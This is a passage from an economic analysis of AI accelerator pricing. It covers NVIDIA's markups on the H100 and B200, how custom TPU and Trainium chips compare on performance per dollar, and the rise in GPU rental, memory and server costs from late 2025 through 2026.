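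Markups may also have changed in the earlier period. If competition among computer makers halved them between 1980 and 2006, that alone would have added 2.7 points a year to Nordhaus's rate.

By contrast, the markup fell from the H100 to the B200, even though demand for AI chips was very strong. The price rose about 25 percent, from $28,000 to around $35,000, while the production cost rose by at least half. This comparison relies on two outside estimates of NVIDIA's costs, but even if the B200 sold for $40,000, its markup would still be below the minimum for the H100.

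NVIDIA's company-wide margin has changed little over the past year, from 73.4 percent in the quarter ending October 2025 to 75.0 percent in the quarter ending July 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that NVIDIA forecasts 71 to 72 percent for the quarter ending January 2027. At the midpoint of that range, the markup would fall from 4.0 to 3.5.

### Why custom chips look so cheap

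Large buyers can avoid NVIDIA's markup by designing their own chips. Epoch AI puts the performance per dollar of Google's TPU v6e at 5.9 times that of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 at 4.4 times. But these figures compare procurement costs for the Google and Amazon chips with an H100 price that includes NVIDIA's margin.

The gap disappears if the H100 is priced on a similar basis, at production cost. It sold for about $26,000 in 2025 and cost less than $4,200 to make, so its performance per dollar would be more than six times as high at production cost, slightly better than the TPU's. A GB200, which uses the same chip as the B200, would score about 10 at production cost, compared with 1.8 at its selling price.

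This adjustment is somewhat unfair to the custom chips, because the prices Google and Amazon pay include their partners' profit. If the partner keeps half of what Google pays as profit, a TPU v6e at production cost would score about 12, slightly ahead of the GB200. The figures therefore do not show which company has the better technology.

They are also a poor guide to what another buyer would pay. If Google sold the TPU v6e at four times its procurement cost, matching NVIDIA's company-wide markup, the chip would score 1.5, better than an H100 but worse than the GB300, which scores 2.3 at its selling price. At twice the procurement cost, the TPU would score 2.9, better than both.

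Google and Amazon save money by using their own chips instead of NVIDIA's, although they have to pay for the design work. Switching could raise their performance per dollar severalfold. But they can avoid NVIDIA's markup only once, and afterwards their costs depend on the same silicon and memory as everyone else's.

### Buyers' costs since late 2025

Since late 2025, buyers have paid more for the same hardware. Rental, memory and server prices have all risen, and NVIDIA plans to raise its own.

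#### Rental prices

Rental prices fell for about two years after the H100's launch. IntuitionLabs reports that by late 2025, renting an H100 cost far less than in 2023, partly because Amazon cut its price by about 44 percent that June. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most people in the market expected prices to fall steeply again as Blackwell chips arrived.

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. These prices come from a SemiAnalysis index, which is based on a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies and customers and checked against actual transactions. By March, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

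Prices for newer chips rose even faster. The investor Tunguz cites an index in which the rent for a B200 more than doubled in six weeks that spring. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 17 GPU models over a longer period. The table combines these figures with prices IntuitionLabs collected from cloud companies in August and October 2026.

| Hourly rent per GPU | Earlier | Later | Change |
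|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (Oct 2025) | $2.35 (Mar 2026) | +38% |
| H100, Runpod | $3.29 (Aug 2026) | $3.99 (Oct 2026) | +21% |
| H100, Amazon prepaid blocks | $5.19 (Aug 2026) | $5.97 (Oct 2026) | +15% |
| B200, spot price | $2.31 (Mar 2026) | $4.95 (Apr 2026) | +114% |
| Chips from 2024 onward, median | $2.12 (Oct 2024) | $5.45 (Nov 2026) | +157% |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, median | $1.35 (Oct 2024) | $1.60 (Nov 2026) | +19% |
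| Older chips, median | $1.77 (Oct 2024) | $1.06 (Nov 2026) | −40% |

The medians cover whichever chips companies list each month, so part of the 157 percent rise probably comes from more expensive models being added. The H100 figures avoid this problem because they track a single chip. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the amount of H100 computing a dollar buys on a new one-year contract fell 28 percent.

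Different measures still give different prices for the same chip. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200's implied rental price at $9.52 in late November.

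If these indexes are comparable, a B200 rents for about 3.5 times as much as an H100. It is only 2.3 times as fast at 16 bits, so renters would get less 16-bit arithmetic per dollar from the newer chip. Compared with Amazon's on-demand H100 price of $6.88, however, the B200 would be the better deal. Rents are a good sign of scarcity, but they are an unreliable way to compare generations because the result depends on which H100 price is used.

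The purchase price of NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, also appears to have stopped falling. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found H100 cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, compared with Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000. Large customers may pay less than these listings.

#### Memory

Memory is now the largest part of an AI chip's production cost. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* covers chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI expects high-bandwidth memory's share to rise further in 2026 because supply is tight.

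Ordinary memory has become more expensive too. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory in servers, were on track to reach about five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised AI server prices in response, by more than their own costs had increased. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled orders, which made rental capacity scarcer. Studies that count only the price of the chip would not include this increase in server makers' markup.

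The effect of a rise in HBM prices on buyers depends on how much of it NVIDIA passes on. If HBM doubled from $15 to $30 per gigabyte, a B200 would cost about $3,600 (56 percent) more to make, including losses from failed packages. If NVIDIA added only that amount to a $35,000 price, buyers would pay 10 percent more and the ratio of price to manufacturing cost would fall from 5.5 to 3.9. If it kept the ratio at 5.5, the price would rise 56 percent.

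So far, NVIDIA has absorbed part of the increase. TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*, a Chinese-language report on NVIDIA's August 2026 earnings call, says the company blamed memory prices for its expected fall in gross margin. A drop from 74.8 to 71.5 percent at unchanged selling prices would mean production costs had risen 13 percent.

NVIDIA plans to pass some of its rising costs on to customers. It told investors that price increases and newer products with higher margins would bring its gross margin to 72 to 73 percent in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) describes this as a lower target that NVIDIA set after absorbing cost increases. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that rising costs had led the company to revise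 its pricing for that fiscal year.

Some of the largest buyers have said how much higher prices are adding to their spending. Epoch AI reports that about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion capital spending plan comes from higher component prices, so the company is paying about 15 percent more for the same equipment. Meta raised its planned 2026 spending by $10 billion and gave the same reason.

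#### Competition

Competition could bring markups down, and NVIDIA's technical lead has shrunk. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison, NVIDIA's best GPU of 2017 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit precision. By 2025, AMD's best was 12 percent faster than NVIDIA's, with similar memory. Google and its partner Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to other companies, although Epoch AI's data do not yet include these sales.

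Neither development has had much visible effect on NVIDIA's prices. Its datacenter revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, and its gross margin rose slightly. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that AMD's advantage is too small to justify switching, because NVIDIA's software is more efficient and more widely supported. The memory shortage also protects NVIDIA, since AMD needs the same kind of memory and cannot easily increase production to undercut it. NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, which may leave even less supply for competitors.

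#### The next generation

A new generation of chips could still lower the cost of computing while the price of each chip rises. NVIDIA has begun to ship Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, which brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026. When buyers moved to Blackwell, their average performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. If Rubin also doubled performance per dollar at Blackwell's prices, a 25 percent price increase would reduce the gain from 100 to 60 percent. Companies that keep buying or renting older chips will pay the higher prices without getting better performance.
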